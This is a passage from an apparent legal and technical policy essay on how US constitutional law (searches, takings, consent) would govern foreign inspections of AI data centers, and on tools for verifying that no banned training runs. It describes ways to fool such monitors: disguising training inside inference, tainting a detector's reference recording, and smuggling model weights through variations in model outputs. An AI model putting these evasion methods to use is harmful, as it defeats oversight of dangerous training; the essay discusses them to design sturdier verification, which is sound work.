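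An inspection under a valid warrant probably fits the exception for traditional searches, even if some of the inspectors are foreign. A US judge would authorize the visit, US officials would escort the team, and the visit would count as a government search for the same reason that the inspectors count as government agents under the Fourth Amendment. A company could reply that the traditional rule covered only its own government's officers. It might cite *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that police violated the Fourth Amendment by bringing journalists into a home during an arrest. But the journalists were not helping the police, whereas inspectors would be carrying out the search. An observer from the accusing country would be harder to justify, because an observer would not be carrying out the search.

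Equipment that inspectors leave behind fits the exception less well. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a New York law took property by making a landlord accept a cable and small boxes on her building. A camera or network tap left in a data center could be a taking for the same reason. The compensation might be tiny, though, since New York had set the usual payment for the cable equipment at $1.

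**Access as a condition of a permit.** No federal law currently requires a permit to run a data center or train a model, so inspectors could not rely on the permit exception today. Congress could create a permit and make inspections a condition, but a company might still argue that using its own computers is an ordinary use of property rather than a benefit from the government. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that growers received in exchange for part of their crop.

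For an AI company, the payment for a few days' access would usually be small compared with the value of what inspectors might learn.

### The claims procedure for chemical inspections

An ordinary takings claim might fail if an inspector stole a secret, because the government could argue that it never authorized the theft. Congress addressed this problem in 22 U.S.C. § 6713. If an OPCW employee or US official takes property while acting under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or under color of it, the statute treats the taking as an act of the United States for a public purpose.

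The owner can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims or, for claims of up to $10,000, in a federal district court. The owner must notify the State Department at least a year before filing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the department must spend that year seeking a remedy by diplomatic and other means. That year does not count toward the deadline for suing.

In court, the owner must first present enough evidence to support a finding that someone from the OPCW disclosed or took the owner's proprietary information without authorization. The burden then shifts to the government to disprove the claim. This gives the owner a large advantage, since leaks from an inspector's memory are hard to trace.

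Because of the words "without authorization," the owner might not be able to make the initial showing if the treaty allowed the OPCW to give the information to another country, even if the transfer destroyed the secret. The owner would then have to rely on ordinary takings law. An AI statute should explicitly cover authorized transfers if the agreement shares inspection results as widely as Scher and colleagues propose.

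Section 6713 also lets people sue in federal district court over torts, which are wrongful acts such as carelessly damaging equipment or conducting an unconstitutional search. The United States cannot use sovereign immunity, its usual protection from lawsuits, as a defense to either kind of claim. If a tort by an inspector or US official results in a foreign company unlawfully receiving or using the owner's property, the owner can separately sue that company.

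There appears to be no public record of a claim under section 6713, which is consistent with the lack of any known trade-secret theft through an OPCW inspection. However, a dispute that the State Department settled during the notice year might not appear in public records. The procedure is therefore untested, including how much evidence shifts the burden to the government.

### A leaked training method

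Suppose an AI agreement copies section 6713. In March, an inspector at an American laboratory reads records that describe an unusual way of ordering training data. The method cuts the computation needed for a new model by 20 percent. In November, a foreign rival releases a model trained in the same way. The American company suspects the inspector and gives notice in January, so it cannot file its claim until the following January, 22 months after the visit.

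The statute lists five factors for the court to consider, among others, in deciding whether the owner has met its initial burden.

| Factor | What the company could show | How the government might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Tests comparing training costs with and without the method | Other improvements explain much of the saving |
| Availability | Only 12 employees could open the records | Researchers had published similar ideas |
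| Legal protection | Passwords and secrecy agreements that made it a trade secret | The company had described the method to business partners |
| Significance | The method gave its models a lead over competitors | The company was about to replace it |
| Appearance elsewhere | The rival used the same unusual order eight months later | The rival discovered it independently |

The timing would help the company most, but it might not be enough without evidence that the inspector saw the relevant records. Ordinary trade-secret suits are even harder to win. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly acquired or used secrets from former xAI employees. Under section 6713, the company in the example would not have to prove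 what its rival knew.

The court would then have to value the loss. Courts usually measure just compensation by the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and they base it on what the owner lost rather than what the taker gained. Training methods have no open market, so the two sides would probably offer different estimates. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the method would otherwise have stayed secret for 18 months.

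| Approach | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing the method | $300 million for experiments and $100 million for staff | $400 million |
| Lost profit | 5 percent of $30 billion in annual sales, at a 40 percent profit margin, for 1.5 years | $900 million |
| Price of a license | Half of what a rival would save by cutting 20 percent from $8 billion in annual training costs, for 1.5 years | $1.2 billion |

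Development cost is the weakest measure, because an experiment's cost is a poor guide to the value of its result. The license price is closer to market value, but a leading developer might never sell its best method to a direct competitor. Lost profit best measures the owner's actual loss, but it depends heavily on how long the secret would have lasted. If the government persuaded the court that the rival would have found the method on its own within nine months, the estimate would fall from $900 million to $450 million.

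Suppose that one inspection in 200 causes a $900 million leak. The government should then expect to pay an average of $4.5 million per inspection, or $180 million a year for 40 inspections, which is roughly twice the OPCW's annual budget. It would pay nothing in most years and $900 million about once every five years. A leak of model weights could cost much more.

Placing the burden of proof on the government adds to the risk because AI developers often reach similar ideas independently. If the government could not prove that an inspector had kept a company's secret, it might have to compensate that company for an idea a rival had developed on its own. A sealed record of every file and screen that inspectors saw would help the government defeat weak claims and help companies prove strong ones.

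These sums could make a government reluctant to agree to inspections, or at least to inspections of training methods. Senators might object to open-ended liability for the acts of foreign nationals. Congress could not limit this liability by setting a low cap on payments, because the Constitution requires just compensation for any taking. The United States could try to recover the money from the inspector's country, but section 6713 allows such a suit in an American court only if the inspector acted at that country's direction or behest.

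Still, $180 million a year is small for the federal government, and a country that considered uncontrolled AI a serious danger might accept the cost. The government could also greatly reduce the risk by keeping inspectors away from the most valuable methods.

### Recent claims against disclosure laws

AI companies have begun to use the Takings Clause against state laws. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources of the data, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data.

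xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, violates its freedom of speech and is too vague. The next day, it posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. The judge, Jesus Bernal, agreed that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could sue, but on March 4, 2026, he refused to block the law while the case continues.

The takings claim failed at that stage because xAI's allegations were too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company explained why datasets can matter to competition but did not allege that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. His ruling therefore does not settle whether forcing a company to disclose a specific secret would be a taking.

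xAI appealed, and on November 18 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. California can enforce the law in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries to comply with it, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law.

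A dispute over an Oregon drug-pricing law may matter more for AI inspections. The law requires drug companies to explain certain prices to the state, which can publish some of what they submit. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's takings claim, partly because companies in a highly regulated industry should expect new disclosure rules. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the case (Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The Court does not appear to have decided yet.

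xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urges the justices to take the case. It points out that pesticide and tobacco companies were heavily regulated too, yet courts protected their secrets. This is a fair objection to a rule that regulation always defeats a claim. But the brief leaves out the part of *Monsanto* that denied protection to the oldest data, where the Court did rely on heavy regulation. What the government had promised mattered more than regulation alone.

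If the Ninth Circuit's reasoning survives, a detailed AI licensing law could support the government's argument that AI is closely regulated and inspectors therefore need no warrant. It could also weaken companies' claims to compensation, though an express promise of confidentiality would still give them a good counterargument.

### Payment afterwards or a court order beforehand

A company that objects to an inspection may want an injunction, a court order that stops the inspection. The Takings Clause rarely provides one against the federal government, because it forbids only taking property without payment. In *Monsanto*, the lower court had blocked parts of the pesticide law, but the Supreme Court reversed that order because the company could sue for compensation later.

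A company suing in federal court has a better argument for an injunction against a state law than against a federal one, because federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay damages from its treasury. Musser notes that the Massachusetts tobacco law was struck down because it offered no way to get compensation. A system that pays companies for lost secrets therefore also helps protect an inspection statute from being struck down. Musser recommends arbitration before any lawsuit, as the pesticide law in *Monsanto* required. Arbitrators with technical knowledge could probably value an AI training method faster than a court could.

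Unlike the Takings Clause, the Fourth Amendment forbids an unreasonable search even if the government offers to pay for it. The April 1997 bill to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) would have weakened that protection by barring injunctions that limited inspections. Its drafters cited a 1932 law restricting injunctions in labor disputes and *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which upheld limits on where people could challenge wartime price controls.

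Hersey and Ventura argued that neither precedent justified the ban. The labor law still allowed injunctions against serious and irreparable harm, and the price-control law sent challenges to a special court instead of abolishing them. The 1997 bill offered no comparable alternative to an owner facing an unconstitutional search. Their argument is persuasive for Fourth Amendment claims, but it would not entitle owners to an injunction against a lawful taking for which they could be compensated.

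Congress appears to have dropped the ban from the Implementation Act of 1998. It instead let owners refuse entry until the government obtained a warrant, and it added section 6713 for losses afterwards. Because the judge who issues the warrant normally hears only the government's side, an owner who thinks it is invalid may have only hours to ask a judge to cancel or narrow it.

For AI, Congress could send these objections to one special court, as it did for wartime price controls, and require a ruling within a day. The company could ask the court to exclude particular training records from the warrant while inspectors began counting chips elsewhere in the building.

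## Consent through contracts, licenses and voluntary agreements

If a company consents to an inspection, the government needs neither a warrant nor any suspicion. At a shared data center, inspectors would often need consent from several companies. The government could ask for consent in advance, as a term of a contract or license, but the courts limit what it may demand this way. None of the published terms that AI companies have accepted so far would allow a foreign inspector in.

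### What makes consent valid

The leading case is *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). A California police officer stopped a car with a burned-out headlight, and a passenger whose brother owned the car agreed to a search. Officers found stolen checks. The Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary in light of all the circumstances, but that the government does not have to prove the person knew he could refuse.

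AI companies have lawyers and would know their rights, so they would more likely claim that they were pressured into consenting than that they didn't know they could refuse. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers into her home after they said they had a search warrant. The Court found no consent, because the officers had in effect told her that she had no right to resist. An official who truthfully tells a data center manager that the government will apply for a warrant if she refuses has probably not coerced her. Telling her that the treaty already required her to let inspectors in would be different.

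Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), consent to a search extends only as far as a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange between the officer and the person consenting, so a company's agreement to a chip count does not allow inspectors to read its workload logs.

### Who can consent at a shared site

Owning a building does not entitle a landlord to consent to a search on a tenant's behalf. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a Georgia landlord smelled whiskey mash at a house he had rented out and let police climb in through a window. The Supreme Court held that he could not give up his tenant's rights. Under *United States v. Matlock* (1974), one person can consent for another if they share access to or control over the property for most purposes.

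| What inspectors want to examine | Who could probably consent |
|---|---|
| Generators, cooling plant and shared corridors | The landlord |
| Leased server halls, chips and cabling | The cloud provider |
| The provider's billing records | The cloud provider |
| Code and model weights on rented chips | The developer |
| Documents that the developer's customers sent in | The customers, unless their contracts let the developer decide |

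A cloud provider's engineers may be able to open a developer's files, but that access alone doesn't let the provider consent to a search, just as having a master key doesn't let a landlord consent to a search of a tenant's home. If the contract lets the engineers open files only for repairs, the provider probably lacks the shared control that *Matlock* requires.

Police may sometimes rely on consent from someone who only appears to have authority to give it, as the Court held in *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990). But the mistake must be reasonable, and officials with the register of a declared data center would usually know that it has several occupants.

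The provider and the developer might also disagree when inspectors arrive. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife agreed to a search of the family home, but her husband was present and refused, and the Court held that his refusal prevailed. The ruling relied on social customs about visiting homes, so it may not apply to businesses. If it did, a developer's representative on site could block entry to a hall that the provider had offered to open.

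Companies could avoid most of these disputes through their own contracts. A cloud agreement could let the provider admit treaty inspectors to count chips but require the developer's separate approval before anyone read its files.

### Facility agreements

The chemical inspection system makes consent easier because companies know in advance what they are agreeing to. The Justice Department testified in 1996 on the early bill that every Schedule 1 plant would need a facility agreement. So would every Schedule 2 plant, unless its owner or operator and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat agreed that it was unnecessary. Lower-risk plants could ask for an agreement, and the US government should then negotiate it.

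Once an agreement was in place, routine inspections had to follow it. The department expected its detailed procedures to encourage owners to consent. This is plausible. A plant manager who knows which rooms and records the inspectors will see has less to fear from letting them in, and the owner gains little by insisting on a warrant if it would allow much the same inspection.

For a data center, the agreement could name the server halls, the fields in each log that inspectors may read and the computer on which they must read them. The chemical rules give the plant's owner or operator a role in the negotiations, so an AI statute would have to add the developers that rent space in the data center. The parties would also need to review the terms whenever the site's entry in the register changes, because tenants and hardware change faster in a data center than in most chemical plants.

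### Why chemical companies agreed and AI companies might not

American chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention did not ban any business they depended on. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because member countries had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with nonmembers three years after the treaty took effect. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main US trade group, estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The association had also advised the negotiators on inspections and confidentiality, so the industry had input into the system it was asked to accept.

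An AI agreement might restrict the industry's main product. A chemical company could comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and keep making fertilizer, but a limit on large training runs would prevent a leading AI developer from building its next model. The developer's secrets are also easier to copy than the chemical company's.

AI companies have some reasons to cooperate. Sources at leading developers said they were working with the government partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Public opinion adds to the pressure. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.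 A company that wants to slow down also benefits if inspectors can confirm that its competitors are slowing down too.

Negotiators could strengthen these incentives by copying the chemical trade rule. If members could sell advanced chips and cloud services only to other members, American companies would have a commercial reason to want the United States to join and to make inspections work.

### Consent as a condition of a contract or license

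The government does not have to buy a company's product or grant it every license it wants, but the unconstitutional conditions doctrine sometimes bars the government from demanding that the company give up a constitutional right in return. In cases about searches, courts have not used a single test to decide when such a demand is allowed.

*Zap v. United States* (1946) is the case most favorable to the government. A Navy contractor had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts, and they found evidence that he had overcharged. The Supreme Court held that, by agreeing to inspection to get the government's business, he had given up any claim to privacy in records related to the contract. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds but still cited the case in *Schneckloth*.

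In *Wyman v. James* (1971), New York ended a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit. The Court ruled for the state. It said that the visit was not a search, partly because refusing it was not a crime, and that the visit would have been reasonable even if it were a search.

Lower courts have since rejected some conditions that require people to consent to searches. Florida required welfare applicants to consent to a drug test, and in *Lebron v. Secretary* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit held that their signatures could not justify an otherwise unreasonable search. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), New York harness-racing workers had signed license applications that included a consent to searches. The Second Circuit allowed officials to search the barns and vehicles at the track, but held that the signed forms did not justify searching the workers' dormitory rooms.

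The Supreme Court has a more definite rule for land-use permits. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city would let a hardware store expand only if the owner gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court held that such a condition must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them.

A federal contract would be the safest way to get advance consent. If the Defense Department bought access to a model, it could reasonably require audits of the servers that ran it. A clause that opened all the company's other data centers to treaty inspectors would go well beyond *Zap*, which covered only records related to the contract. In a free-speech case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court similarly distinguished conditions that define a government program from those that control what recipients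 do outside it.

Export licenses give the government a strong starting point because the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A license to ship chips abroad could require the seller to record where the chips went and show those records to inspectors. A condition that opened the seller's own research laboratory to inspection would be much harder to justify, since the laboratory has little to do with the shipment.

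A company may also have little real choice about consenting. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. If officials threatened similar controls unless a company admitted inspectors, a judge might well find its consent involuntary.

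The weakest option is a **data center permit**. Cities and counties issue most of these permits to regulate such things as noise, water and land use. Foreign inspection of training records has no obvious connection to those concerns, so a permit condition requiring it would probably fail the *Dolan* test if the condition took a property right. Congress also could not order local officials to impose the condition, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) bars Congress from making them run a federal program. But if a company built on federal land, the federal government could write inspection terms into the lease.

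A **license to train large models** would fit the inspections best, because both would be meant to control dangerous training. It would also leave developers the least choice, since a company that refused could not train large models. As in the Florida and racing cases, a court would probably ask whether the inspections were reasonable, even if the company had agreed to them. The license would then help the government mainly by setting clear limits on the inspections and supporting an argument that frontier AI is closely regulated.

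### Why Congress closed this route for chemicals

Under section 6712 of the U.S. Code, the government may not require anyone to waive "any right under the Constitution" for purposes related to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in return for a federal contract or "any benefit from the United States". This covers more than Fourth Amendment rights. For example, the government could not make a chemical company give up its right to compensation for a leaked secret as a condition of selling to the Army.

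The section still allows officials to ask for consent. It does not cover state or city permits, or prevent the government from punishing violations. President Clinton's 1999 Executive Order 13128 authorizes the Commerce Department to suspend or revoke export privileges under a separate part of the Implementation Act, but as a penalty for chemical weapons offenses, not for refusing an inspection.

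Because section 6712 applies only to chemical inspections, Congress could leave such a provision out of an AI statute. Supporters could point out that advance consent would let inspectors in without waiting for a judge, and that it could cover cameras and sensors that stay on site all year, for which administrative warrants are poorly suited. A company that disliked the terms could also choose not to sell to the government, just as it could turn down a private customer that wanted to audit its servers.

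The argument against requiring advance consent is that the federal government buys AI products, controls their export and might soon license their training, so it could make refusal ruinous for a company. The government would gain little from advance consent to routine inspections, because a judge will readily issue an administrative warrant. It would gain much more from advance consent to challenge inspections, which would let it avoid the criminal-warrant rule that the Senate insisted on in 1997. But a statute that used consent to avoid that rule might lose senators' votes and companies' support.

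Congress would do better to keep the clause and add narrow exceptions. One could cover equipment that runs a product the government has bought. Another could allow monitoring devices under a training license, as long as the statute lists what they may record. Neither exception should cover challenge inspections.

### What AI companies have already accepted

In 2026, leading developers agreed to more outside review than before, almost all of it American. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

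On June 2, the President ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for the most capable models (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The framework gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’* that only a select group of companies would know its details.

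The broadest commitment is the accord that President Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The one-page text has four parts, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous cybersecurity, biological and chemical abilities.
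- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories left open the possibility of turning its terms into law later.

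The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on December 3. They are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They have set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

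The published terms do not give foreign or international inspectors access. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its board, not to another government. The auditor checks whether safety controls work, which would not show how many chips a company has or whether it has hidden a training run. On the day he signed, Trump said of cooperating with China on AI, "Why would I want to do anything?"

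The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Both companies own large data centers and rent chips to AI developers. Even if the accord had allowed inspections, its signatories could not have consented to a search of data centers that Microsoft or Amazon controls.

The audits could still help inspectors indirectly. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court required an accounting firm to give tax officials the papers it had prepared while auditing a client. An AI auditor's working papers might be open to a similar demand, so before companies let auditors record anything sensitive, they may want Congress to specify who can obtain the papers.

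### When a company withdraws consent

If a company withdraws its consent during a search, officials must stop unless they have another legal basis to continue, but they need not disregard what they have already learned. In *Mason v. Pulliam* (1977), a taxpayer lent his records to a tax agent and later demanded them back. The Fifth Circuit required the government to return the records and any copies it had made after the demand, but the withdrawal did not invalidate what the agent had lawfully done before it.

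Inspectors who had counted half the chips in a data center could report that partial count. US officials would need a warrant to let them finish, and the treaty's deadlines would keep running in the meantime.

If the company had promised access in a contract, the government could end the contract or sue for breach, but the promise would not entitle officials to enter by force. A company that withdrew from the September accord would face no stated legal penalty, although it might fear that the government would respond with export controls.

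Courts allow some regulatory searches to continue after a person withdraws consent. In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that an airline passenger who had started security screening could not stop it by deciding not to fly, because the search did not depend on his consent. The same rule might apply to monitoring under a training license if a court found the monitoring reasonable without the developer's consent. Otherwise, the government could suspend the license of a developer that switched off the sensors, but it would probably need a warrant to check that the training had stopped.

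## Technical checks that reveal less to inspectors

Companies would have less reason to refuse an inspection if inspectors could learn, without seeing model weights, code or customers' data, whether a cluster had run a banned training job. Some narrow checks, such as counting chips and filming exits, could start now. Sensors that recognize training from a chip's electric current have worked well in small tests. Nobody has yet demonstrated a system that can account for all the work of a large data center.

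In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. The field is growing. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

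*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's review published by David (in Somerville) on December 1, 2026, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to turn back on. Baker and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that cheaters could probably get around the hardware-based checks until research had made substantial progress.

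### Accounting for a data center's time

Most proposals resemble a financial audit. The company declares every job its chips ran, and inspectors confirm a sample of them. They then compare the declared total with the work the chips could have done. A banned training run needs a lot of chip time, so the company passes if the unexplained time is too little for such a run.

Inspectors would have little margin for error. A training run at the 10²⁴-operation limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 96 percent of that time to rule out a banned run. If the operator could spread the run over a year, they would have to account for about 99.7 percent.

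The company can keep the details of each job secret by giving inspectors only a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of that job's record. When inspectors challenge a record, the company loads the original into a secured computer, which reports only whether the record matches the hash and shows that the job followed the rules.

Inspectors can challenge a random sample of records instead of every one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in a thousand (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of challenges needed does not grow with the size of the data center.

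| Check | What inspectors would see | What would stay hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Serial numbers and movements of equipment | Everything the chips compute | Usable now |
| Current and power sensors | Electrical readings, or only an alarm | Code, weights and data | Promising in small tests |
| Network gateway | Hashes of the traffic | The traffic itself | A design without a hardware test |
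| Re-running samples | Whether the results match | Code, weights and data, if the computer is secure | Promising on small models |
| Cryptographic proofs | Proof that a statement is true | Everything else about the job | Too slow for frontier models |
| Reports from chips | A rough location or a summary of use | Whatever the report leaves out | Location tools are arriving, but usage reports need more secure chips |

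### Counting, sealing and filming the chips

After checking the chips against the register, inspectors would put a numbered seal on each rack and point cameras at the exits. A broken seal or a missing serial number would show that someone had opened a rack or removed a chip. The cameras don't need a view of any screen, so the footage would show little beyond the movement of staff and equipment.

Inspectors could also limit what the sealed chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favor a cap on the speed of connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. Inspectors would examine the cables and the device that caps the speed, without needing to see any code. A cheater would have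 to add a cable or alter the device, and inspectors could detect either change by physical examination.

This approach needs only minor changes to existing technology, but the groups of chips would have to be small. At the rate in the draft agreement, 128 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three months without any outside connection. The cap would also be useless at a site where a developer has permission to train large models.

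### Measuring current and power

The pattern of current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded a GPU's current for five seconds at a time and built a classifier from labeled examples. On model families it had not seen before, the classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU using readings from the chips themselves. An operator who could falsify those readings might fool their classifier, whereas an outside probe measures the current directly.

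Both teams also tried to hide training from their own detectors. The hardest method to detect was diluted low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and hides each update in a long period of ordinary inference. In Gargiulo and Kulp's version, the update took up about 1 percent of the recording. Detection fell to 43 percent in one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test that looked for individual updates raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98 percent, but inspectors cannot design such a test for an evasion method they have not anticipated.

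*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on declared work, so that it flags everything else. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, served a model, trained one or ran other programs. Some of the training was disguised in one of five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

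These are strong results for a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. If 10,000 chips each had a probe with the same error rate, inspectors would also get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips set off alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips.

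The main weakness is the reference recording, from which the detector learns what declared work looks like. Inspectors make it on the company's chips while the company controls what those chips do. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed training that ran alongside declared inference. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not have noticed the problem.

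Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that no training took place during the recording, perhaps by examining the code. They would also need to return on several days, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The initial visits may thus need to be fairly intrusive, even if the sensor later reveals almost nothing.

### Monitoring the network

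A secret training run is little use if nobody can get the results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It would send inspectors a hash of the traffic, while the company kept the original data. Inspectors could later challenge any hash, and a secured facility would check whether the traffic came from a declared job.

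A cheater might hide messages in the unused parts of network packets or in the timing between them. The gateway would overwrite the unused parts with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. The company and the inspectors would both contribute to the random numbers, so neither could choose them alone.

A larger leak would come from the AI model's answers. The same model can give slightly different answers when someone re-runs it, and a cheater could encode information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a small unit of text). In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some recent inference software already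 does so under fixed conditions.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built similar packet-cleaning devices that reach that speed. The gateway also depends on inspectors finding every other way data could leave the building, including by radio.

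The inspectors would see only hashes, but the company would have to keep its customers' prompts and documents for as long as the agreement required. The company might also have a contract with a hospital or law firm that requires it to delete their data quickly. Congress would need to decide which duty prevails and prevent other agencies from using the stored data for their own investigations.

### Re-running samples on a trusted computer

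To check a declared training run, inspectors could pick a short stretch at random. The company would load the model's weights from the start of that stretch, together with the code and data, into a trusted computer. The computer would repeat that part of the training and report whether the resulting weights matched the declared ones. If the company had lied about its data or method, they usually would not match.

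Exact matches can be hard to obtain because the same calculation may give slightly different results on another chip. *OVIG* (2026) describes an audit that compares gradients, the adjustments a model makes during training, and accepts differences within a range measured in experiments. This protects honest companies from false accusations but lets a cheater make small deviations within that range. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors still need ways to detect code and data designed to pass the re-run while hiding something else.

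Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, developed a system that checks a training run while it is under way. It signs a record of every update, including fingerprints of the weights and data, and replays a random sample of updates on the trainer's own machines. With the system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is modest, but it was measured on a model 500 times smaller than one with a trillion parameters.

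Liu and Sharma designed the system to check claims in research papers, and a government would be much harder to guard against than a researcher. The system is secure only if the trainer cannot forge or alter a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Even a valid record shows only how one model was trained, not what the other chips were doing.

Scher and Thiergart call a data center that all sides trust "a tall order". The company would have to put its model weights there, and inspectors should not get a copy. The safest arrangement would be a small computer with no outside connection, kept in a room that both sides guard inside the company's own building. After the computer had displayed its answer, the company would erase the memory under supervision.

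### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a guarded room. It lets a company prove mathematically that, for example, a run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing anything else about the run. The company feeds the full record of the computation into a proof program, and inspectors receive a short proof that they can check on their own computers. A proof of a false claim would almost certainly fail the check.

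The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, that figure, rounded up to one second, would become about 28 hours for a trillion-parameter model, and a training run has many thousands of updates. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent analyses consider such proofs promising but impractical at frontier scale. A faster method would help companies more than any other advance in this area, because the weights would never have to leave their usual machines.

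### Reports from the chips

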